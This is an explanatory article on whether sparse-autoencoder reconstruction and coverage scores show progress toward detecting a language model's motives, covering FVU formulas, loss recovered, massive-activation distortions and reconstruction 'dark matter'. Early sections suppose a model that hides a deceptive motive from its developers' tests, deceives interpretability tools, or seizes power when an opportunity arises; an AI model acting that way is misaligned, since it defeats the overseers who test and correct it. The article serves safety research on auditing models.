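# Can reconstruction and coverage metrics show how close interpretability is to reading a model's motives?

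## What is measured, and why anyone wants a number

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out the computation inside it. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, consists of billions of numbers set by an automatic training process, and nobody writes down what each number is for. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the field's aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. Researchers are still far from that with large models, so they report partial progress as scores that measure how much of a model's internal activity they can rebuild from parts they can name, how many of its concepts they have found, and how much of a behaviour a small set of its parts can reproduce.

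Much of the interest in these scores comes from the hope that interpretability could reveal a model's motives. A motive here is an internal state or computation that makes a model pursue some outcomes over others across many situations. A model with a motive to deceive its developers might behave well in every test they give it, and then only examining its internals would expose the motive. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls finding out what models are thinking "a task of overriding importance". Whether a better score brings anyone closer to identifying motives depends on what the score measures.

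### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers by arithmetic. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. An activation is the list of numbers, or vector, that the model holds at one layer for one token. In the sentence "We reached the Golden Gate Bridge just before sunset," the activation for "Bridge" halfway up the stack may have thousands of numbers. Those numbers contain the information that this is a famous bridge, that it is in San Francisco, and that the sentence is in English.

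Single numbers in the list rarely match such concepts one for one, so researchers look for directions instead. A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to stand for one concept. The activation extends far along that direction when the concept is present and hardly at all when it is absent. The classic example is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out near "queen", as though royalty and gender each had a direction. The definition of a feature is not settled. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic paper on which much later work builds, considers three working definitions without committing to any.

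A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but for a great many more that are nearly at right angles. Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can exploit this. They built tiny networks that had to squeeze a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Here $W$ is a table of learned weights, $b$ is a learned offset and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A network with five features and two dimensions kept only the two most important features when the features were active most of the time. When the features were rarely active, the network stored more of them, in overlapping directions. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it causes some interference between the features. The interference seldom does harm when features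 are rare, because rare features seldom occur together. Language has many rare features. For example, Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have information about several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably turn up in fewer than one token in a million.

### Sparse autoencoders

Because of superposition, nobody can list a model's features simply by listing its neurons. The usual tool for pulling the features apart is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rebuild each activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary of features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. For an activation $x$, the autoencoder produces the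 approximation

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,W_i$$

in which $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active (zero or more) and $b$ is a constant offset. Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity small, on average over many activations:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|W_i\|$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. In all three autoencoders, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

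The largest dictionary includes a Golden Gate Bridge feature whose strongest activations almost all fall on references to the bridge. The feature also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Weaker activations fall on similar bridges and other monuments. In the sentence about the sunset, the autoencoder would rewrite the activation at "Bridge" as a large amount of this feature plus smaller amounts of others, with some error left over. Templeton and colleagues calculated explained variance from the size of that error and reported at least 65%. They did not present this figure as a measure of understanding, and wrote that they had no gold standard for judging a dictionary and that the training objective was only a proxy for what they wanted, which was interpretable features that explain what the model does.

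### Circuits and ablation

A feature is a reading at one place in the model, while a circuit is a set of parts and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. If the text continues "The bridge is in the city of" and the model predicts "San", the circuit might run from the tokens of the bridge's name, through the Golden Gate Bridge feature in the middle layer, to later parts that raise the probability of "San".

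Researchers test such a proposal by ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of the model's activity and seeing what changes. If they set the bridge feature to zero and the probability of "San" drops sharply, the feature was contributing to the answer. If the probability stays the same, either the feature played no role or the model has another way to produce the same word. Researchers can also switch off everything outside the proposed circuit and score the circuit's faithfulness by how much of the behaviour remains.

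### What a motive could be inside a model

None of these definitions mentions goals, and there is no agreed definition of a motive in terms of a model's internals. The survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats goals as internal mechanisms, which leaves open what kind of mechanism to look for.

The simplest candidate is a stored objective. Some identifiable part of the model would represent the outcome to bring about, and the rest of the model would use it to select actions. Anyone who located that part could read it, and might even be able to overwrite it with a better objective. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a mostly hostile critique of the field, calls overwriting the objective promising because researchers wouldn't have to reverse engineer the whole model.

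A motive might instead be a disposition spread over many circuits. A model could flatter its users because one circuit tracks what the user believes, another favours agreeable phrasing and a few more make corrections less likely, even though nothing in the model represents flattery as an aim. The same critique cites an argument that a system can be deceptive even if no single part is dangerous, because of how its parts interact with each other and the outside world. To describe such a motive, researchers would have to describe how the circuits act together.

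Some states may also arise only in certain contexts. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, in a passage the critique quotes, compares a deceptive model to a factory cleaning robot that has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. A model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may have no plan to do so, but might still seize it if an opportunity came. Researchers who inspected the model on everyday text would find no plotting, because none would be happening.

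How useful a score is depends heavily on which of these pictures is right. The goal-relevant computation is the part of a model's processing that researchers would have to understand to say what its motives are. For a stored objective, it could be tiny. For a spread disposition, it could include much of the network. For a state that depends on context, it might not run at all on the text researchers use to compute the score.

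### Presence, absence and "enumerative safety"

A developer who wants to release a powerful model may have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Sharkey and colleagues discuss interpretability as one source of such evidence. Interpretability can support the claim that a model has a particular motive, or the very different claim that it has no dangerous motive.

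A single good finding can establish that a motive is present. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, an account of conversations with one of the founders of the field, now at Anthropic, describes an audit that relies on this. Before deployment, the developer examines the model with every available tool. If the tools reveal that the model has learned to pursue a dangerous proxy for what the developer intended, the developer discards it and trains another. The developer can make that decision even if most of the model remains unexplained. According to the account, the audit requires that the model not be actively deceiving the tools.

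The finding must be about a motive, and a feature that represents something bad does not by itself establish one. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying, deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned against reading much into their existence, since knowing about lies differs from being able to lie and from actually lying. Any model trained on crime novels will represent deception somewhere. In a later edition of the paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the team add that a satisfactory analysis would probably have to cover the circuits these features take part in.

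To show that no dangerous motive is present, researchers would have to look nearly everywhere. Elhage and colleagues gave an early version of this idea in 2022, when explaining why superposition matters for safety. They wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate, and thought the most promising route was to identify every feature in it. A complete list would act as "a universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation", letting researchers make statements about all of the units rather than only those they had found. In a footnote they conceded that "there is no deception feature" is the wrong statement to aim for, since a model that represents the world will represent its unsavoury parts too. Researchers would instead use the list to show that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits.

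*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) credits Elhage and colleagues with the ambition it calls enumerative safety, which is to explain a model's computations through a complete list of its features, well enough to guarantee that the model will not do things such as deceive. In *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note on his team's long-term aims, Olah (2023) explained why this guarantee is so hard to get by other means. Machine learning normally deals in averages over a known range of inputs, whereas "a model will never lie" is a claim about the worst case, including inputs unlike any in the tests. A complete set of features would give researchers a finite list to go through. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative.

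Others doubt that checking features would work even with a complete list. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that danger is not a property of single features, just as a substance's danger can't be determined from its individual atoms. A feature that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous system or merely to one that can recognise a gun. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the underlying premise, roughly that a model's computation consists entirely of features. If that premise is false, checking every feature could still miss something. I think the 2022 footnote partly answers the first objection, because it already moved the claim from features to circuits. But this makes the task larger, since there are far more possible combinations of features than features.

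Interpretability researchers have also become less hopeful about completeness. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told Rob Wiblin in a July 2025 interview that he no longer expects the field to fully reverse engineer models, and now sees interpretability as one useful tool among many. Without a complete list, a developer who searched and found nothing has to say how thorough the search was, and a number is an attractive way to do that.

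A small calculation shows how such a number would work. Suppose a developer gives a dangerous motive a one-in-ten chance before looking, and inspectors then examine a share $c$ of the model's computation. Suppose also that the motive, if it exists, sits in one spot, that this spot is equally likely to be anywhere, and that the inspectors would recognise it on sight. If they find nothing, Bayes' rule puts the remaining chance at

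$$\frac{0.1\,(1-c)}{1-0.1\,c}$$

which is about 3.7% when $c$ is 65%, 0.6% when it is 95% and 0.1% when it is 99%. A published score that could stand in for $c$ would let an outsider judge the strength of the developer's claim. But the sum assumes a stored objective, which is the most convenient of the possible kinds of motive, and it assumes that the score measures computation inspected. Explained variance measures the size of an error.

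### From a higher score to a named motive

Anyone who treats a rising score as progress toward reading motives relies on a chain of inference with four steps:

1. The metric rises.
2. Researchers therefore understand more of the model's computation.
3. The newly understood part includes goal-relevant computation.
4. Researchers can therefore name the motive.

A higher metric may not mean more understanding. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* considers destroying 95% of the circuits in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and in the much larger GPT-4. GPT-2's output might change a great deal, while GPT-4's might not, because the surviving 5% could be enough to get most of the common tokens roughly right. This is a conjecture, but if it holds, a large model can have far more unexplained structure than a small one with the same score on prediction quality.

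Understanding more of a model need not mean understanding its goals, either. A dictionary could gain several points of explained variance by representing bridges, commas and French verbs more accurately. Researchers could also look at the computation relevant to goals without recognising it. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* gives the example of situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, which probably draws on features as innocuous as the date, the location and the user's current needs.

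Researchers can also identify a model's motive without following the chain. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) mentions a team that quickly identified a test model's objective using a sparse autoencoder. The team prompted the model toward worrying behaviour, looked at which features became active, and then looked at the training examples that activated the same features. The search succeeded because the autoencoder's dictionary happened to contain a revealing feature, and it would have succeeded even if the dictionary had scored poorly on everything else.

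## Reconstruction error: how much of an activation is recovered

Templeton and colleagues report an explained variance of at least 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet. Research groups calculate this score in different ways, and the choice of method can turn a mediocre score into a nearly perfect one.

### From an activation to a score

The calculation starts with an activation $x$, which the autoencoder encodes into a list of feature strengths and then decodes into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper that OpenAI first released in 2024, do this with a TopK autoencoder:

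$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b$$

The encoder multiplies the activation by a table of learned weights, $W_{enc}$, to get one number for each feature in the dictionary. TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then adds the remaining features to the offset $b$, as in Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders.

Suppose the activation at "Bridge" extends 3 units along a direction for famous bridges, 2 along a direction for English text and 1 along a direction for San Francisco. Suppose also that the three directions are at right angles and that the average activation is zero. An autoencoder with $k=2$ keeps the first two directions and drops the third. The squared error is $1^2 = 1$ and the squared length of the activation is $3^2+2^2+1^2 = 14$, so the autoencoder has missed one fourteenth of the activation, or about 7%.

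Researchers average both quantities over many activations and divide. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}, \qquad \text{explained variance} = 1-\mathrm{FVU}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction. An FVU of 1 means the autoencoder does no better than always outputting $\bar{x}$, and a worse reconstruction scores above 1.

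The score measures only the size of what the autoencoder missed. In the example, the explained variance is high, at 93%, but if the text continues "is in the city of", the model needs the missing 7% to predict the next word.

### Baselines and averages

Leaving $\bar{x}$ out of the denominator can greatly inflate the explained variance. For example, an autoencoder might output (10, 0) for both (10, 1) and (10, −1). The squared error is 1 each time. The average activation is also (10, 0), so the variance around it is 1 and the explained variance is zero. That score is fair because the output is the same for both activations. If researchers forget to subtract the average, the denominator becomes 101 and the same autoencoder scores 99%.

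The order of averaging and dividing matters too. Stefan Heimersheim, then a researcher at Apollo Research, warned other researchers in an online note that they were using rival definitions of FVU under one name:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_A = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n\|x_n-\hat{x}_n\|^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n\|x_n-\mu\|^2}, \qquad \mathrm{FVU}_B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n\frac{\|x_n-\hat{x}_n\|^2}{\|x_n-\mu\|^2}$$

$\mathrm{FVU}_A$ is the standard statistical definition. $\mathrm{FVU}_B$, which he found in the packages SAELens and SAEBench, divides each activation's squared error by its squared distance from the mean and then averages these ratios, so activations close to the mean count for more than they do in $\mathrm{FVU}_A$. Suppose one activation lies at a squared distance of 100 from the mean and has a squared error of 10, while another lies at a squared distance of 1 and has a squared error of 0.5. The explained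 variance is about 90% by $\mathrm{FVU}_A$ and 70% by $\mathrm{FVU}_B$.

Heimersheim had run into this problem when he tested whether a high explained variance is evidence that activations are sums of sparse features. He used k-means clustering, which doesn't assume that they are. It sorts activations into groups and replaces each activation with the centre of its group. He first reported that clustering explained up to 90% of the variance in Pythia-70M, a very small open model, about as much as autoencoders with more than a hundred active features. After he corrected his calculation, the range fell to 72–87%. The figure for one clustering of layer 4 fell from 80% to 72%, and he attributed most of that drop to the definition of explained variance. He also found that the two definitions gave roughly proportional results within a layer, so comparisons between autoencoders should still hold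 if they all use the same formula.

Even by the corrected figures, clustering can explain more than 70% of the variance without splitting activations into concepts, which makes it a useful baseline. Better autoencoders often reach 90% or more. Heimersheim considered his result evidence neither for nor against them. He thought the autoencoders he had compared with clustering might be weak, and he suspected that reconstructing activations isn't that important anyway.

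### The trade-off with sparsity

An autoencoder can always improve its score by using more features at once. In the bridge example, explained variance is 64% with one active feature, 93% with two and 100% with three. But a reconstruction that uses as many features as the activation has dimensions explains nothing, because it is only the same numbers in another form. Researchers therefore report the score alongside $L_0$, the average number of active features per token.

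Gao and colleagues measured the trade-off on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when it appeared in 2023. They trained many autoencoders on one layer, five sixths of the way through the network, and fitted a curve to the error. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the first version of the paper, gives the fit as

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50\,+\,0.26\ln k\,-\,0.017\ln n\,-\,0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32\,-\,0.085\ln k}$$

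where $n$ is the size of the dictionary and $L$ is the squared error relative to always predicting the mean. For a dictionary of 16 million features, the formula gives an error of about 0.30 with 32 active features and 0.23 with 128. The right-hand term does not contain $n$ at all. Even an endlessly large dictionary would, if the fit held that far, leave an error of about 0.20 with 32 active features and 0.18 with 128. Gao and colleagues had not expected such a floor and suggested that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or plain noise.

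They also explained why a better trade-off is not always an improvement. An infinitely wide autoencoder with one active feature could hold a separate entry for every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly at the lowest possible $L_0$, but a reader would learn nothing from its dictionary. To a lesser degree, the same problem affects every comparison between a small dictionary and a large one, because more entries make a low error easier to reach.

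### Loss recovered

Researchers can also judge a reconstruction by how much it harms the model's predictions. They run the model on ordinary text, overwrite the activations at one layer with their reconstructions and let the later layers carry on as usual. They then measure the cross-entropy $H$, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower value means better predictions. *Aligned Training* (2026) gives the standard formula for loss recovered:

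$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^{*}-H_{0}}{H_{orig}-H_{0}}$$

$H_{orig}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $H^{*}$ is the loss with reconstructions in place, and $H_0$ is the loss with the activations set to zero. According to *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a score of 1 means the reconstruction does not raise the loss, 0 means it is no better than zeros, and a negative score means it is worse than zeros.

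The loss recovered score depends on how much the model's loss rises when zeros replace the activations. Suppose the loss is 2.0 normally, 2.5 with the reconstruction and 12 with zeros. Loss recovered is then 95%, although the typical probability on the right token has fallen from 13.5% to 8.2%. If researchers had used the average activation as the baseline, and the loss had risen only to 4.5, the same reconstruction would have scored 80%. Gao and colleagues objected to the zero baseline because zeroing the main stream of activations is so destructive that even a very poor account of the model's behaviour can score well. They reported that their 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4 scored 98.2%.

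A score so close to its maximum can do little to distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one type of autoencoder scored 0.972 with a small training set and 0.967 with one a hundred times larger. Both versions had nearly two thousand features active per token, far more than researchers usually allow. The paper concludes that functional behaviour does not guarantee feature reproducibility.

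Explained variance and loss recovered usually rise together. Gao and colleagues found a consistent relationship between squared error and harm to predictions when they enlarged the dictionary and held the number of active features fixed. The relationship did not hold when they changed the number of active features after training. It also did not hold in Karvonen's (2025) experiments. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* took autoencoders trained only to minimise squared error and, for the last few percent of training, also trained them to preserve the model's predictions. This shrank the cross-entropy gap by 20–50%. Several kinds of fine-tuning gave similar gains that did not add up when combined, which suggested to Karvonen that they corrected a common error that is easy to fix. Results were mixed on SAEBench, a set of tests that includes how well features isolate known concepts.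 A developer could therefore report a much smaller cross-entropy gap without having a better list of concepts.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that the two scores ranked two methods in opposite orders. The first method, a transcoder, is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to imitate one of a model's processing blocks through sparse features. The second, cruder method keeps only some of the block's own neurons and passes their output through a simple learned correction. On Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, the cruder method had a much higher FVU than the transcoders but disturbed the model's predictions less. The paper concludes that some of the structure transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour, at least on the text tested.

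### GPT-4 with a tenth of its training compute

Gao and colleagues wanted a score that was meaningful in absolute terms. Language models improve predictably with more training compute, so any level of loss corresponds to an amount of compute. If a model trained with compute $C$ has loss $H(C)$, and its loss is $H^{*}$ with the autoencoder in place, researchers can find the compute $C'$ at which $H(C') = H^{*}$ and report the ratio $C'/C$. With the 16-million-feature autoencoder in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI's announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, described this as roughly ten times less compute.

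The 10% and the 98.2% describe the same reconstruction, and they differ so much because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If the loss shrank in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$, for example, a model with a tenth of the compute would have a loss only 12% higher. Developers spend most of their compute on achieving small differences in loss, and converting loss to compute makes those differences visible.

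The 10% figure describes the damage from one autoencoder at one layer, not how much of GPT-4 anyone understood. A reconstruction can preserve predictions with features that nobody can interpret. OpenAI wrote that many of the features had no clear pattern to their activity, and that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features. Gao and colleagues tried to address the problem of interpretation on the much smaller GPT-2. They wrote a simple rule for each feature, a set of short token patterns with wildcards, and used the rules to set how active each feature should be. They then rebuilt the activations from these simulated features and measured the loss. The result was better than what they could get by explaining pairs of adjacent words. That is a low bar, but it tests explanations rather than reconstructions.

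Heimersheim wrote that he liked expressing losses in terms of compute or model size. Any score based on loss also depends on how hard researchers test the replacement. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test for a method that splits each table of a model's weights, rather than its activations, into many simple pieces. For any given input, the method looks for a small set of pieces that is sufficient. The researchers trained the pieces on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters so that the model's output would stay close to the original when the unneeded pieces were fully or partly removed, even if an adversarial procedure chose what to remove, whereas the method they built on chose at random.

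### One direction with nearly all the variance

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found a distortion in explained variance that is much larger than the disagreement over formulas. Many language models produce enormous values in a few dimensions of an activation at a few tokens, often including the first token of the text. These massive activations can be nearly the same whatever the text is about. The model uses them to make attention sinks, which are tokens that receive attention from the rest of the text. Because variance depends on squared distances, a few enormous values can account for almost all of it.

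The two researchers trained TopK autoencoders, with 64 active features, on a middle layer of each of ten open models. They measured how much of the activations' variance lies along the first principal component (PC1), the single direction in which the activations vary most. PC1 held about 70% of the variance in the least affected model and 99.9% in the most affected. An autoencoder can rebuild one direction almost perfectly, so in these models it gets a high score before it has rebuilt anything else.

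Delisle and Tan therefore computed a second FVU after removing PC1 from both the error and the activation. They call it content FVU:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{content} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|P_{\perp}(x-\hat{x})\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|P_{\perp}(x-\bar{x})\|^2}$$

The operation $P_{\perp}$ deletes whatever lies along PC1 and leaves the rest alone. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, the usual score is a weighted average of the two parts:

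$$\mathrm{FVU}_{total} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{PC1} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{content}$$

In the experiments, error along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of all error, so the left-hand term is negligible and $\mathrm{FVU}_{total} \approx (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{content}$. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ is 99.888%, so $1-w_1$ is 0.00112. The autoencoders left 33% of the content variance unexplained, and multiplying 0.33 by 0.00112 gives a total FVU of about 0.0004. The standard formula would therefore give 99.96% of the variance as explained.

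The table gives the explained variance that Delisle and Tan measured on held-out text for five of the models. The right-hand column gives the values for their repair, PC1 bypass.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | Explained, standard score | Explained outside PC1 | Explained outside PC1, with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67.0% | 78.2% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 85.9% | 86.3% |
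| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 74.5% | 75.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.7% | 71.6% | 72.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 78.3% | 78.5% |

The standard score even ranks the models in the wrong order. Of the nine models with full results, Qwen has the best standard score but the worst content score, while Gemma-2-9B has the worst standard score and ranks in the middle on content.

The difference matters a lot to a developer who wants to argue that a search was thorough. If the developer wrongly used explained variance as $c$ in the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, a one-in-ten probability of a dangerous motive would fall to about 1 in 22,500 with an explained variance of 99.96%, but only to about 1 in 28 with 67%.

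The size of the distortion depends on how researchers prepare the activations. Gao and colleagues rescale every activation to the same length before encoding it, so the enormous ones no longer count for more. Delisle and Tan found that, for one of OpenAI's published GPT-2 dictionaries, content FVU was 10.9 times total FVU on the original activations but only 1.03 times on the rescaled ones. They found a typical ratio of about 2 in Gemma Scope 2, Google's dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models. In Qwen Scope, a set for Qwen models, the ratio was about 99 on all tokens but close to 1 once they filtered out the extreme activations, as its developers had done in training. Leaving out the first token of each text cut PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

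### The most important features recur least

Massive activations also distort how researchers choose which features to study. A common method is to ablate each feature and rank them by how much the model's loss rises. If the top-ranked features are real parts of the model's computation, they should recur in a second autoencoder trained on the same data from a different random start. Delisle and Tan counted a feature as recurring if the other autoencoder had one pointing in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

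In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 that would be expected among 50 features chosen at random. The top 50 recurred less often than the dictionary as a whole in every model where the first principal component (PC1) accounted for at least 93% of the variance. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 accounted for less, around nine in ten of the top features recurred. The low recurrence was confined to the top of the ranking; across whole dictionaries, importance and recurrence had a weak positive correlation in every model.

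The cause is that a TopK autoencoder has infinitely many equally good ways to rebuild a single direction. It can use one feature that points along PC1. It can also use two features that lean away from PC1 on opposite sides, so that their sideways parts cancel:

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\;v \pm \sin\theta\;u, \qquad v = \frac{d_{+}+d_{-}}{2\cos\theta}$$

Here $v$ is PC1 and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it. Each training run arrives at a different $u$ and in practice uses dozens of leaning features, which Delisle and Tan call tiles. Tiles make up about 1% of a typical dictionary.

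These features look important because their components perpendicular to PC1 cancel, and removing one feature leaves the other's uncancelled. If both features lean 80 degrees away from PC1, removing one creates a squared error about 8.3 times as large as that of removing both, which loses the whole signal. The ablation therefore mostly measures damage made possible by how the autoencoder represents PC1. Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the perpendicular component of each top feature, which left the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In four of the models, that alone reproduced 88–100% of the damage.

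Penalising large feature strengths during training discourages an autoencoder from learning tiles, because leaning features must be stronger to rebuild the same signal. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty for GPT-2, the share of top features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. Autoencoders of the older kind, trained with a penalty like Templeton and colleagues', had stable top features in every model. But adding the penalty for GPT-2 hardly changed the reconstruction. Content FVU stayed at 0.139 and total FVU at 0.005, so the standard score was still as misleading.

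### How far the repair goes

Delisle and Tan's main fix, PC1 bypass, subtracts the PC1 part of each activation before training and adds it back to the reconstruction afterwards. The language model still receives the signal it uses for its attention sinks, and the autoencoder can use its features for everything else. In the affected models, the share of top features that recur rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. With existing dictionaries, researchers can exclude features with a noticeable PC1 component from the ranking, which raised recurrence to 77.5–96% without retraining.

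Bypass also improved reconstruction, but the gain was large only in Qwen-2.5-7B, where content error fell by 33.9% and the harm to the model's predictions fell by 44%, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats per token (a nat is the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). In the other models, content error fell by 0.8–4.9%.

The corrected rankings also found features that worked better for editing behavior in three models. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five features from the top 50. They counted an edit as a success only if a control edit to a noun other than the subject left the verb unchanged. With the standard ranking, the success rate was zero in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Leaving PC1-aligned features out of the ranking raised it to 9%, 32% and 4%, respectively. The rate stayed at zero in Pythia-160M and was about 65% under every ranking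 in Gemma-2-2B.

The standard score remains misleading even with better training. With bypass, the Qwen autoencoders explain even more of the total variance, 99.98%, but still leave 22% of the content variance unexplained. Researchers who rely on total FVU could also reject a real improvement. Delisle and Tan tried whitening, which rescales the activations so that no direction dominates. In Qwen, it cut content error by 39% but raised total error to 2.4 times its old value. The only solution is to report the error outside PC1 separately. Even with bypass, that error is substantial, at between 11% and 28% of the content variance across the nine models.

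## Dark matter: what reconstruction leaves out

Researchers use the term "dark matter" for the part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures only the average size of this part. Reading the autoencoder's features reveals nothing about it, so a developer who wants to rule out a dangerous motive needs to know what the dark matter consists of.

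### Two meanings of the phrase

In a July 2024 note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, Olah used the phrase in another sense, to mean features too rare for any dictionary yet trained to contain. He compared dictionaries to telescopes that first show only the brightest stars. His team had trained a dictionary with 13 million features, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude can also answer questions about small coffee shops in the city and about which streets intersect. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer in the training text. Passages that the model has memorised might also have their own features. He thought such rare features could be the vast majority, although less important than the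 common ones, and that without a much more efficient method researchers might never find features below some frequency.

A dictionary can lack a huge number of features in Olah's sense and still leave a small error. Suppose it lacks a million features, each of which is active on one token in a billion and accounts for 5% of an activation's variance when active. Tokens then have 0.001 missing features on average, and all the missing features together add only 0.005 percentage points to the FVU. The error can also be large for reasons unrelated to rare features.

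Even researchers who use "dark matter" to mean reconstruction error don't always measure the same quantity, and a figure for one quantity can't be used to infer another. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) found three quantities reported under the name: the share of variance unexplained, the weighted share of a circuit's paths that run through error terms, and a count of prompts based on whether researchers found the resulting explanation satisfying.

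### Predicting the error from the activation

The most detailed study of the error is *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, by Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024). They used published dictionaries for three open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. They left out the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier to reconstruct. They then fitted a linear function to predict the error from the activation, using 150,000 activations, and tested its predictions on the rest.

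Linearly predictable error is a sign that the dictionary has missed some directions. Suppose a dictionary has features for famous bridges and English text but none for San Francisco. The error is then always the San Francisco part of the activation, and a fixed table of weights that picks out that direction predicts it perfectly. If the dictionary does have a San Francisco feature, but the encoder sets it too high or too low depending on which other features are active, no fixed table of weights can predict the error well.

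Engels and colleagues first predicted only the error's squared length, and accounted for 70–95% of its variation, depending on the model, layer and dictionary. The paper's headline figure is over 90%. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity or the activation's length, did much worse except in the first few layers. They then predicted the whole error vector, which is harder because the direction must be right as well as the length. The share they could predict ranged from 15% to 72%, which they summarise as about half. This share was lower for larger dictionaries and for those with more active features.

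The autoencoder's reconstructions were about 10% too short, but this does not fully explain the error. If it did, the error would be a scaled-down copy of the activation, and the cosine similarity between the predicted error and the activation would be close to 1 rather than about 0.5.

### Three parts of the error

The linear prediction provides a way to split the error. Engels and colleagues added the predicted error to the reconstruction and measured what was still missing:

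$$\mathrm{FVU}_{nonlinear} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\; \hat{x} + Bx\big)$$

Here $B$ is the fitted table of weights and $R^2$ is the share of variance explained. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, this nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features stayed near 60. Total error fell, so the improvement came from the linear part. The researchers concluded that the features a small dictionary lacks must contribute to its linear error.

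They then fitted a curve to total error, a power law plus a constant. If $m$ is the number of features in the dictionary, $C$ is the level at which the curve flattens out and $N$ is the nonlinear error, the split can be written as

$$\mathrm{FVU}(m) = \underbrace{A\,m^{-\alpha}}_{\text{absent features}} + \underbrace{(C-N)}_{\text{lasting linear error}} + \underbrace{N}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

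As an invented example, suppose a dictionary leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, the linear correction reduces this to 15%, and the curve flattens at 20%. Absent features then account for 10 points, lasting linear error for 5 and nonlinear error for 15. For the real dictionary with about 16,000 features at layer 20, the linear and nonlinear parts were about equal.

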